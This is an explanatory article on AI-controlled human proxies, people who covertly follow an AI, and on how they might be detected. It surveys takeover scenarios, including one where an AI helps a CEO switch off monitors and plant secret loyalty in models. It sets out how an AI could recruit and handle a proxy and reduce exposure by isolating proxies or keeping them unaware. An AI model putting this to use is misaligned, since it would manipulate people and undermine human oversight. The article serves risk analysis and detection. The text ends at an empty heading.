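# AI-controlled human proxies: people who covertly take orders from an AI, and how they could be detected

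## What an AI-controlled human proxy is

An AI-controlled human proxy is a person whose words or actions are wholly or partly decided by an AI, while other people believe the person is acting independently. The AI that gives the instructions is called the controller. It may pursue its own goals or be controlled by another person, a company or a state. Instructions reach the proxy through a channel, such as an earpiece, a phone, smart glasses or a chat the evening before.

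A human proxy could give an AI access and trust that software lacks, such as a seat in cabinet meetings or a twenty-year friendship with the minister. So far this worry is largely hypothetical. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) covertly directed a trusted insider. The closest real examples are laboratory set-ups, cheating at chess and politicians who consult chatbots, and each matches only part of the description.

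### Three degrees of control

Suppose a finance minister relies on one trusted adviser, and a mid-sized bank is about to fail.

In scripted control, the tightest arrangement, the AI supplies the exact words or moves. For example, a microphone carries the minister's question to an AI, and the adviser hears the AI's answer through an earpiece and repeats it aloud almost as it arrives, a technique psychologists call speech shadowing. The social psychologist Stanley Milgram called a person who speaks words that someone else supplies in real time a "cyranoid", after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac woos Roxane through a handsomer man. In *The Body That Speaks*, Gillespie and Corti (2016) use "echoborg" for a cyranoid whose words come from a computer program, a set-up they have tested in experiments. They point out that a politician reading a speech also voices someone else's text, but that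 a prepared text cannot adapt when the listener asks something unexpected.

In a looser arrangement, called tasked control, the AI sets the tasks and the person decides how to carry them out. Each morning, the AI might send the adviser a list: get the regulator's draft report, have lunch with the deputy governor of the central bank, and keep the largest creditor off Thursday's agenda. The adviser picks the restaurant and the excuse. The AI gives up control over the adviser's wording but gains the use of the adviser's tact and local knowledge.

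In a still looser arrangement, the adviser asks an AI before every big decision and then argues for its answer in their own words. Alternatively, the AI sends the adviser one suggestion a month, just before the minister makes a decision. Both are advised control, meaning occasional guidance. An adviser who asks for guidance controls what the AI hears about and when. If the AI chooses when to send a suggestion, it has to know when the minister is about to decide.

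### Why one suggestion a month could be enough

Chess, where the effect of rare help can be measured, gives a reason to doubt that these arrangements rank in the same order by danger, with the earpiece at the top. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026), the chess program Stockfish played both sides at the strength of a modest amateur, while a full-strength copy, stronger than the world champion, could replace a fixed number of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each average came from a million games.

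| Help given to White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move, well timed | 0.705 |
| Two moves, well timed | 0.822 |

One expert move at the right moment helped nearly three times as much as five at random moments, while one at a random moment didn't help at all. At each turn, the helper estimates how much White's expected final score would rise if the strong engine moved now and the weak player then carried on alone. It compares this with the largest rise it could expect by waiting for a later chance, and steps in only if acting now compares well enough. Most moves in a game are routine and the weak player handles them adequately, but the result depends on the few that aren't.

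A minister's year is probably similar, with many meetings that change little and a few close decisions that nobody can easily reverse. In one of those decisions, a yes or no, which is one bit of information, may determine whether the bank survives.

The analogy is loose in several ways, though. The games were between programs, and Keren estimates that human players, who squander advantages more often, would score about 0.63 with one well-timed move. The helper was also far more skilled than the player. A chess engine can score any position fairly reliably, which nobody can do for a banking crisis. And the helper saw the whole board at every turn, even though it rarely gave instructions. A controller that speaks once a month would still need a steady view of the minister's business, whether from the adviser's own reports or from access to their mail. Rare guidance does make the controller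 harder to detect. In the simulations in *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026), even a purpose-built test had negligible power against subtle assistance.

### Who knows, and whose ends the advice serves

A proxy can be knowing or unknowing at any degree of control. A knowing proxy is aware of following an AI, while an unknowing proxy either is unaware of this or does not know whose ends the instructions serve. The adviser might believe that the monthly message comes from an old party colleague. Or the adviser might know that it comes from a commercial assistant, but not that somebody has tuned the assistant to favour one of the bank's creditors.

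The second possibility does not require a rogue AI. A November 2023 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, predicts that assistants will whisper cues during conversations and that users will learn to pause before speaking to hear them. In a workplace version, the prompts would raise productivity but also nudge employees to work long hours and reject unions. The employees would know about the voice but would still be unknowing proxies, because they would mistake prompts that serve the company's aims for help with their own. The essay is a forecast and reports no observed cases.

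Some people may know about the AI's role while others do not. For example, the minister may know that the adviser drafts with a chatbot when parliament does not. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) compares Irish departments' rules on AI use, which differ. The Department of Children requires staff to disclose AI-generated content. The Department of Enterprise tells staff to be transparent about significant use and holds them fully responsible for the result. The Department of Transport bars AI from drafting replies to parliamentary questions but allows it to produce first drafts of some official documents. An official could follow all of one department's rules and still surprise a citizen who assumed that a person had written every word.

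The AI may be pursuing its own ends, or a rival state may be typing requests into it. An adviser with an earpiece would look the same to an observer in either case, so proof that someone is a proxy would not show who or what is behind them.

### Open users, stand-ins and deepfakes

Many officials take advice from AI without being its proxies. Romania's digital minister, Bogdan Dumitru, said on television in November 2026 that several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) search the country's laws for flaws on his behalf. According to Mediafax's *Ministrul Digitalizării are consilieri virtuali*, the agents interact with one another, but Dumitru never lets them contact outsiders, publish anything or act in his name. When critics objected that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had invited officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting, Lee answered that Google's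 Gemini had been consulted on the point. His answer set off an outcry, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Critics could object to Gemini's role because Lee had disclosed it.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, is a slightly more borderline case. Kyle had said in an interview that he often used ChatGPT, but his actual questions came out only when New Scientist obtained them under freedom of information law. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* lists some of them, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts would reach the widest audience. Nothing in the records suggests that ChatGPT set Kyle's decisions, and the government said that it did not replace officials' advice. In a great deal of ordinary AI use, people are similarly open about the habit but not about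 each occasion.

A declared stand-in openly hands over far more. In 2024 Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor on a promise to let a chatbot govern. He had built the chatbot, VIC, on OpenAI's technology. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reported that he offered to serve as its "meat avatar". According to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024), Miller's filing gave the chatbot's name for the ballot, and VIC was to make all political decisions. StateScoop reported that Miller would have attended ribbon-cuttings and signed the paperwork for whatever VIC decided. The county clerk ruled that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter, so the ballot carried Miller's name. OpenAI shut off access because its terms forbade political campaigning, and Miller rebuilt the bot on the same service. He received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%.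 He then announced an alliance to promote the same arrangement, with humans as the "legal and physical intermediaries" for AI decision-makers.

This is about as much control as a person can give an AI, but Miller was not a human proxy, because every voter could know that VIC would make the decisions. The clerk, the company and the electorate could each refuse because Miller had told them. The clerk's reasoning would not have applied to a candidate who kept quiet about VIC.

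A deepfake, a synthetic image or voice passed off as a real person, is also different from a human proxy. Gillespie and Corti classify speaking agents by body (mechanical, virtual or human) and by the source of their words (human or artificial). A deepfake has a virtual body, so a meeting in person exposes it. Meeting the minister's adviser in person would not expose the adviser as a proxy, because the face, the passport and the shared memories are all genuine.

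### Whether following good advice is control

The adviser who asks an AI before every big decision may do so gladly, because the answers are good. People have long argued over whether this counts as control, using a short story as their example. *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012) describes a magic earring that first tells the wearer they would be better off without it. If they keep it on, its advice is always better than their own ideas and always aims at their happiness. The earring starts with major life decisions, moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and ends with instructions for single muscles, which the wearer obeys by reflex. In the terms used above, the wearer gradually moves from advised to scripted control without ever objecting. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following the advice, and most ended up rich and much loved. The priests who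 prepared their bodies found that the neocortex, the part of the brain used for deliberate thinking, had wasted away.

On the usual reading, the wearer has lost something that success can't replace. When one reader wrote that it hardly mattered who was living such a pleasant life, Scott Alexander asked whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate the brain, absorbed its goals and then lived the same life, only better. In *Sadly the Whispering Earring* (2026), Dentosal applies the worry to months of using the chatbot Claude as a diary and coach. Tasks postponed for years were getting done. Dentosal would ask for feedback on a choice between job offers but keep the decision, and could not tell whether the arrangement was temporary support for learning to manage alone or was weakening that ability.

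*Contra the Usual Interpretation of the Whispering Earring* (2026) defends the earring. It argues that the earring serves no foreign goal and opens with a warning that a deceiver would have left out. It also reasons that if wearers still act like themselves without a working neocortex, their memories and character must be running in the earring, which makes it more of a prosthesis than a possessing spirit. The essay compares the earring to stimulants for attention deficit disorder, which also help people do what they already wanted to do, and few would call that a loss of self. One commenter replied that the earring is a different mind because it chooses differently from the wearer. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied an engine's moves, the commenter argued, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. The essay grants that current chatbots are neither perfectly aligned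 nor guaranteed to be honest.

In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, a commenter quotes a later post in which the author explains that the parable was about becoming too powerful oneself, not about outside technology. Another commenter replied, with some justification, that the text describes a separate mind replacing the wearer's, whatever the author meant.

Both camps are arguing about what happens to the wearer. But a human proxy also affects the people they deal with, and for those people the defence of the earring is less reassuring than it seems. A minister who listens to a wearer in the late stages is hearing the earring, however well the wearer is doing, so someone who follows an AI willingly can still be a proxy.

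At the looser end, a reader of the same essay on the forum The Motte suggests a usable test, which is that a person receiving ordinary guidance still has to interpret and apply the advice, and can change or reject it. An adviser who treats an AI's advice this way is using a tool. But the test depends on what the adviser would do with bad advice, which a long run of good advice never reveals. The story avoids this problem by stipulating that the earring is always right and always on the wearer's side. *A Market of Whispering Earrings* drops that assumption and imagines companies selling rival earrings, some of them with other products to promote.

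### How common ordinary use is

Anyone looking for a proxy would have to search among the many people who use AI for ordinary reasons. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion active users, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). The polling company Gallup has asked American employees about AI at work since 2023, when 21% used it at least occasionally. By the autumn of 2025, nearly half did, and 12% used it daily, according to a survey of more than 22,000 workers reported in The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) puts overall use at 52% and daily use at 15% in the second quarter of 2026. At that daily rate, about 1,500 people in an organisation of 10,000 would consult an AI every working day. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend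 Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration and mental effort.

Chatbot use among politicians and officials is harder to count, and it is uneven. In March 2026 the US Senate's technology office cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official work. According to Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools*, the office's memo includes talking points and briefing material among the uses of Copilot. In Britain, Tech.eu reported, a freedom of information request found that neither Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business. Narayan has urged members of parliament to stop writing their speeches with ChatGPT, after an analysis found they were increasingly doing so.

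To an observer, much of this everyday use already resembles advised control. The Independent describes a 70-year-old sales assistant at a Home Depot in Florida who consults an AI on a personal phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. It also describes a California art teacher who scribbles a note to parents and has a chatbot set the tone. The customers and parents can't tell from the words alone how much of them came from the person.

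## Theory: why and how an AI might act through people

Two decades before ChatGPT, writers on AI risk were discussing how an AI might act through people. They first asked whether a very capable AI, kept on a sealed computer and able only to exchange text with one person, could talk that person into releasing it.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devised a game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI, and someone who could not imagine being persuaded played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. Under the rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including stubbornness, but has to keep talking. The AI player may not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. Yudkowsky stood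 to lose $10 in the first game and $20 in the second, and won both. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports winning one and losing two of three later games, played for much higher stakes. Other people have played since, including Tuxedage, who reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds, and Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal. At most, they suggest that some people who feel sure they would resist persuasion are wrong. Each gatekeeper made only one decision, in a game, whereas a human proxy has to keep acting for the AI in front of colleagues, perhaps for years.

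The rules gave the gatekeeper sole authority and no friends to consult. Yudkowsky set aside the possibility that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a phone. He proposed, but did not run, a version with a committee, in which the AI could speak secretly to any member and any member could tell the others. That version is much closer to recruiting someone inside an organisation.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how an AI might take over through a long campaign rather than a single conversation. SuperSummary's outline of the book lists social manipulation, hacking and technology research among the "cognitive superpowers" that a mature superintelligence could have. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, divides Bostrom's takeover scenario into four phases: the AI helps researchers improve it, takes over the work of improving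 itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open. Human proxies would be most useful during the secret preparation, when the AI would still lose an open fight.

### What a person supplies

A person can give an AI a body, legal standing, access and other people's trust. The body matters most where there is no network connection. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, makes this point in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a proposal for using AI to recruit spies. It says that a human insider is often the only way into a computer network with no link to the internet, and that leaders often discuss their most sensitive plans face to face, away from any device. Legal standing lets a person sign a contract, vote on a board or run for mayor, which the chatbot VIC could not do in Cheyenne. Trust, such as the minister's trust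 in an old friend, is probably the hardest of the four to get any other way.

In some places an AI would not need a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) deals with AI companies that hand their own research to AI agents. A misaligned agent there would already be an insider, and could plausibly influence its successors' training so that they shared its aims. Human proxies therefore matter most where law or custom still keeps software out, as in a cabinet room or a court. They would become less useful to a controller as more organisations gave AI agents their own accounts and authority.

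### A movement, a company head and many rivals

More recent scenarios describe which people an AI might work through. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* is about an AI that cannot copy itself out of its datacentre and could be switched off by its operators. The AI considers winning over the few people who run it, but the company might split unless it won over everyone important almost at once, and alarmed outsiders could still shut it down. So the AI tries to make a shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible.

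It does this by giving the same movement different meanings for different groups. True believers find something close to a religion. More practical people treat the religion as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between humans and the AI. Elites hear that the AI will win anyway, so they had better join. Each better-informed group also has a reason not to tell the others what it knows.

Most of these followers would not be human proxies, because they would support the AI openly. A legislator would be a proxy if they privately thought resistance was hopeless, took the AI's guidance on votes and cited economic growth in public. The author describes the model as very uncertain. It requires one AI to be well ahead of its rivals and to spend a long time at a middling level of capability, where it can sway populations but not seize infrastructure. The author also assumes, from a general reading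 of history, that 25 to 30% of the public adopt fanatical beliefs fairly readily. One commenter added that the AI need not be scheming, since a company could tell its AI to do the same thing.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a takeover that needs far fewer willing people. The head of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The AI tells him that it could make the company's future models secretly loyal to him if someone switched off certain monitors and opened certain databases. He asks a few compliant employees for the missing permissions, claiming that they are for a confidential inquiry into insider threats. The employees grant the permissions, believing that they are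 helping to catch spies.

By the time government oversight begins, the next model already serves the CEO. When members of the oversight committee think about taking more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Within about a year, its successor advises nearly everyone with ambitions. It writes speeches and suggests what to post, but does this better for the CEO and his allies, and it quietly sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. The rivals are unknowing proxies because they don't know that their AI adviser favours the CEO.

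An AI that advises all the rivals does not need to predict who will win. Suppose five politicians competing to lead a party each consult a confidential adviser by phone, and all five advisers are the same AI. It learns every campaign's plans, and whoever wins will already be used to consulting it. A human spymaster would struggle to maintain five such relationships without making a mistake. The arrangement is weaker if the candidates can choose from several independent AIs, because they could compare the systems' advice, and a badly served candidate might switch.

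The AI Futures Project's members put the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over first. These are guesses, and the scenario depends on demanding assumptions. AIs must reliably acquire the goals their developers intend, while nobody can reliably check what those goals are. The group admits that these assumptions are in tension. It also points out that a CEO using a loyal AI would look the same from outside as an AI using a CEO whom it later meant to betray, and that the CEO himself might be unable to tell which was happening.

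### Recruiting and running a proxy

Intelligence services have long experience of persuading people to work secretly for someone else. Case officers, who recruit and run spies, traditionally sort motives into four types, abbreviated as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or coercion) and ego. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, finds this too crude. Of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, most said money was their only or main motive. Coercion works badly because coerced spies tend to be resentful, do as little as they can and may turn on their handlers.

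The case of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames shows what the mnemonic leaves out. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, intending to sell some information once, for $50,000. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him, then told him that his safety was their only concern and asked how they could protect him without knowing who could inform on him. Although he had already been paid and nobody had threatened him, Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union.

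Burkett proposes replacing MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (the tendency to do what others seem to be doing). This was a personal proposal, although Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, describes it as a 2013 change to CIA training.

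Recruitment has six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either passing the spy to another officer or ending contact. An AI that wanted to recruit the finance minister's adviser might go through them as follows.

The AI would first look for people who see the minister just before decisions. It would then assess the adviser's motives from whatever it could read, such as posts that hint at debt or a missed promotion. To develop the relationship, it might send an unusually good briefing note, which creates a small obligation, and be pleasant, well-informed company. It would then make a trivial request, such as for an internal telephone directory, which is Burkett's classic example. Someone who has handed over one harmless document, and thinks of this as sensible cooperation, will find it easier to hand over the next.

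The AI would make its recruitment pitch only after that, and might stress that the chance was brief and that others had taken it. With an unknowing proxy, the AI could skip the pitch and let advice turn gradually into tasks. It would then handle the proxy by setting those tasks, warning of dangers and watching for signs of strain, much as handlers on messaging apps already do with strangers they never meet. The last step could be easier for an AI than for a case officer, who moves to a new post every few years and has to transfer the spy's trust to a successor.

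Some people might help an AI with little persuasion and no payment, a motive that would count as ideology in the MICE framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers users who grow so attached to an AI that they try to remove its restrictions on ethical grounds, though it is very uncertain how common such motives are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast in which losing access to a future AI feels like losing a laptop and a best friend at once.

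SCSP wants American agencies to automate much of this cycle. It illustrates the idea with a story written by a language model and set in 2028. An AI called MARA notices a frustrated researcher in a foreign ministry and, with a case officer's permission, befriends the researcher on a technical message board under a false identity. After about a week, the officer takes over and arranges a meeting, posing as a corporate recruiter. During the meeting, MARA sends the officer prompts through a wearable device. The officer is therefore also taking covert guidance from an AI, though the story presents only the researcher as being handled.

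The proposal is attractive mainly because one system could develop hundreds of potential sources at once. SCSP would still require a named human to approve each recruitment and each risky task. A misaligned AI would have no such supervisor, but it also couldn't offer recruits much of what an agency can, such as a new passport, an escape route and the visible backing of a state.

SCSP's account of trust is not quite consistent. It says in one place that an algorithm cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray their country, and in another that the target comes to see the AI as an unusually understanding friend. Kremidas-Courtney cites trials in which chatbots were more persuasive than professional debaters, but winning an argument is very different from sustaining years of secret work. SCSP also expects that sources might well turn on the agency if they discovered they had risked their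 lives for a machine. This gives an AI controller a strong reason to hide that it is an AI, and so to prefer proxies who don't know they are working for one.

### When nobody recruits anyone

People could lose control of important decisions without any of this effort. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with no one plotting it. Companies that let AI make decisions move faster than companies that keep close human oversight, so the cautious ones lose business and either do the same or close. Governments and cultural institutions come under similar pressure. Societies now serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this protection weakens as they depend on people less.

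In this account, the minister's adviser relies on an AI because every other adviser does and someone who spent three days on a memo would look slow. The AI need not have any goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control of a system without an AI gaining it.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Exposing a recruited proxy removes a hidden influence, at least in one place, but little changes when an adviser is exposed for having stopped thinking independently, because the replacement will face the same pressures. In the second case, a search for earpieces and secret handlers would find nothing, and full disclosure would not help much if everyone already knew and carried on.

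The processes could also combine. Once most advisers habitually follow the same few AI systems, anyone who can alter one of those systems gains many unknowing proxies without recruiting them individually. The later stages of the AI Futures story depend on this. When the AI starts favouring the CEO, the people it steers already rely on it for ordinary reasons.

### Whether the proxies would leak

The main practical objection to a network of human proxies is that people talk. They confess to a spouse, boast, break down or leave a phone on a table. If each of n knowing proxies has an independent chance p of exposure in a given month, the chance that at least one is exposed that month is

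1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one proxy stays hidden. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n proxies stay hidden, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is exposed. Over several months, the exponent becomes n times the number of months. The results below use a p of 1% purely as an illustration.

| Knowing proxies | At least one exposure in a month | At least one exposure in a year |
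|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.8% |

Skilled and committed proxies would be better at avoiding exposure, but perhaps not by enough to keep a group of them hidden. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. Someone with a monthly exposure risk of about 0.36% would have an even chance of lasting that long. A group of fifty people with that same risk would still have a nearly 90% chance of at least one exposure within a year, and most spies are probably not as careful as Montes.

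Recruitment adds a risk that the table leaves out, because people who refuse can also report the approach. If an AI approached 500 people to gain 50 proxies, and each of the 450 who refused had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 99%. American recruiters in the Second World War learned to reduce this risk by hinting, letting the other person make the first concrete suggestion and leaving themselves a way out. A single report of a strange online approach might also lead to no action. Still, approaching hundreds of people at once, which SCSP counts as an advantage, creates hundreds of possible witnesses.

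A controller can weaken the objection by isolating the proxies from one another and by keeping them from knowing that they are proxies.

Isolating proxies from one another limits the damage when one is exposed, though it does not change the chance of exposure. In a ring where everyone knows everyone, one confession may end the operation, so fifty proxies who each have a 1% monthly risk of exposure would have about a 0.2% chance of getting through a year without one. If each proxy knows only the controller, about six would be exposed in that year and 44 would remain in place. This assumes that one exposure does not lead investigators to the rest. If all fifty received their instructions through the same app, one seized phone might be enough to find the others.

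Unknowing proxies reduce p itself. Someone who believes that the monthly message comes from an old party colleague has no secret to confess or guilt to relieve, and could honestly deny working for an AI if questioned. Authoritarian rulers have often relied on such people. The AI Futures Project mentions "pawns" who helped dictators without knowing much of the plan. The same note adds that recruiting a knowing accomplice may also remove a potential whistleblower, which the formula doesn't account for. If the head of security joins the plot, one more person could leak, but nobody in that office is left to receive the complaint.

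Both methods make the controller's influence less precise. It cannot tell an unknowing proxy what the goal is, so the proxy cannot adapt well when circumstances change. Every request must also seem reasonable to the person receiving it. The adviser might gladly tell an old colleague how the minister is leaning, but would probably balk at keeping the largest creditor off Thursday's agenda without a good explanation. Isolated proxies cannot coordinate, so two of them might mistake each other for opponents and block each other's work unless the controller manages every step.

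An AI could handle that coordination more easily than a human spymaster because it can hold many conversations at once, but it would still have trouble with timing. In the chess simulations, one well-timed move helped far more than several random ones, and a proxy who follows suggestions only some of the time, or a day late, may miss the decision that mattered. The objection is therefore strong against a large conspiracy of people who know what they are doing, but much weaker against a handful of isolated people or a large number of unknowing ones whom the controller needs only to nudge.

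### Measuring influence in bits

Whether a nudge amounts to control is partly a matter of degree, and one way to measure that degree is mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose the adviser faces a series of yes-or-no choices, and that both the adviser and the AI answer yes half the time. If the adviser agrees with the AI in a share a of cases, equally often whether the AI says yes or no, the mutual information per decision is

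1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

Full agreement gives 1 bit, because the AI's answer fully determines the adviser's. Agreement in half the cases gives 0, since coin tosses would match as often. Agreement in 75% of cases gives only about 0.19 bits, and 90% gives about 0.53. An adviser who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would also score 1 bit, which is reasonable, because anyone who knew this could steer them perfectly.

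The measure also corrects for agreement by chance. If the adviser and the AI each independently approve 95% of routine requests, they will agree about 90% of the time but share no information. However, the number of bits doesn't reflect how important a decision is, since whether to rescue the bank and whether to order fish can both be one-bit choices.

Mutual information also doesn't show who influenced whom. Its value is the same whether the adviser is following the AI, the AI has learned the adviser's preferences and is repeating them back, or both have read the same central bank report and drawn the obvious conclusion.

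*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) uses these measures to study when a person and an AI become, in effect, a single individual. It simulates a user, an AI and the user's surroundings, each switching between two states, with the user learning by trial and error which kind of prompt works best. The idea behind the model is a vicious circle in which asking the AI is easier than finding out for oneself, so the user gets out of practice and asks more often. When the simulated AI influenced the user strongly and changed slowly, the mutual information between them stayed high, and the paper describes the pair as acting like one unit.

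They use transfer entropy to find the direction of influence. This measures how much one party's past helps to predict the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past predicts. If the AI's advice on Monday helps to predict the adviser's position on Tuesday, after allowing for the adviser's position on Monday, information appears to be flowing from the AI to the adviser. They can then run the calculation in the other direction and compare the two results.

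In the case that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call parasitic, the user strongly influenced the AI but learned almost nothing from it. The mutual information rose early and then fell, as the AI learned what it needed and stopped tracking the user. This is nearly the reverse of a human proxy, whose controller has to send information as well as collect it. A relationship can be bad for the person without the AI controlling what they do. Hu-Bolz and Stovold also say they have not yet calibrated the model with data from real people, so it offers a way to measure these relationships but does not estimate how many users are in either position.

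Transfer entropy can mislead too. If the AI reacts to the central bank's report on Monday and the slower adviser reacts on Tuesday, the AI will seem to influence the adviser even if the two never communicate. A more reliable test would be to change the AI's advice at random on some close decisions and see whether the adviser's choices change with it. The company that runs the AI could do this, and so could a controller checking how well a proxy obeys. An investigator who has the adviser's decisions but no record of the AI's recommendations could not calculate any of these quantities.

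## Experiments in which people spoke an AI's words

In 1977, psychologists began running laboratory experiments in which a person spoke words supplied by a second, hidden person, to see whether anyone noticed. In 2015, Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie replaced the hidden person with a chatbot. Their work is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of a human proxy scripted by an AI.

### How speech shadowing works

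Researchers use "shadower" for the person who speaks and "source" for whoever supplies the words. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) describes a typical set-up. A hidden microphone carries the conversation to a soundproof room next door, where the source listens and answers into another microphone. A short-range radio sends the answer to a receiver in the shadower's pocket. A wire loop under the shadower's clothes then passes it to a wireless, flesh-coloured earpiece.

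Practised shadowers trail unfamiliar speech by about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of a syllable. They can do this because hearing and speaking seem to be closely linked. *The shadow of a doubt?* describes an early experiment in which people either repeated whichever syllable they heard or gave one fixed syllable whatever they heard. Having to pick the right syllable slowed them by only 30 to 60 milliseconds, less than having to pick the right key slowed people in a similar test. According to *Brain activity during shadowing of audiovisual cocktail party speech*, some researchers think that shadowers can largely skip working out what the words mean, although the task does hold their attention. Corti found that trained shadowers had enough attention to spare for suitable body language.

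The shadower adds very little delay. Most of the pause before an answer comes from the source, which has to hear the question and start producing a reply.

The shadower still controls gaze, facial expression, gesture and posture, and a badly timed smile can make good words seem false. Both the shadower and the voice in their ear influence tone, because shadowers drift towards that voice's pronunciation. Dufour and Nguyen (2013), in *How much imitation is there in a shadowing task?*, compared people who were told to repeat words with people told to imitate the voice. The imitators' pronunciation shifted further towards the voice during the task, but in a later test both groups had shifted equally.

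### Milgram's pilots and their replications

Stanley Milgram is best known for experiments in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. He saw his work with shadowers as related, with the source telling a person what to say rather than what to do. He never published the shadowing work. The US National Science Foundation twice refused to fund it because its reviewers thought the method was clever but lacked a clear research question. Milgram died in 1984, and much of what is known about the work comes from a talk he recorded that year and from his papers at Yale, which Corti examined.

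In one pilot, 20 adults each talked with one of four shadowers, aged 16 to 32, who repeated Milgram's words. Afterwards, none of the adults agreed with a statement that the person had been repeating radio messages. In another, Milgram spoke through boys of 11 and 12 while panels of teachers interviewed them. He then told the teachers that the interviews had a very unusual feature, but none could name it when asked. One teacher had noticed a boy's earpiece and wondered whether he was hard of hearing. In a filmed demonstration, several assistants took turns every few minutes supplying the words, and the listener carried on as if talking to one person.

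Milgram couldn't show much of his learning through the boys. He hoped for questions about Freud or Wittgenstein, but some teachers stuck to fractions and parts of speech. Teachers rated one boy's knowledge of art at twelfth-grade level when he spoke Milgram's words and at eighth-grade level when he spoke his own. In social studies, the subject nearest to Milgram's own, speaking Milgram's words raised the boy's rating only from ninth grade to tenth.

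The pilot with adults had no comparison group, so Corti and Gillespie added one. Forty adults each spent ten minutes with the same 26-year-old man, who spoke for himself with half of them and repeated a 23-year-old woman's words with the rest. Nineteen of the 20 who heard his own words agreed that he had spoken his own thoughts, as did 17 of the 20 who heard hers. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference. Nobody in either group thought he was repeating radio messages.

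They then asked 72 adults, in panels of three to five, to interview either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor for 20 minutes. Each interviewee sometimes spoke for himself and sometimes repeated the other's words. In each of the four arrangements, one of the 18 interviewers agreed that the interviewee was repeating radio messages, so suspicion was equally common whether or not he was.

The averages below come from Corti's thesis. Independent raters scored the difficulty of the questions from 1 to 5 and the interviewers' written comments on intelligence from −1 (unintelligent) to +1 (intelligent).

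| Source of the words | Person speaking | Words per turn | Difficulty of questions | Judged intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Professor | 72 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| Professor | Boy | 17 | 2.6 | 0.94 |
| Boy | Professor | 15 | 2.6 | −0.37 |
| Boy | Boy | 13 | 2.0 | 0.68 |

The interviewers noticed the mismatch but attributed it to the person in front of them. The boy's words seemed bright when he spoke them himself and rather dim when the professor spoke them. A few interviewers wondered whether the boy understood the long words he was using, which is fairly close to the truth, but they didn't suspect a hidden speaker.

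If this result carries over to the minister's adviser, a run of strange remarks would probably make people think the adviser was tired or out of their depth. The result also suggests that a controller is better off with a proxy who is already an expert, because people would ask an expert harder questions and would not be surprised by sophisticated answers.

### Three experiments with chatbots

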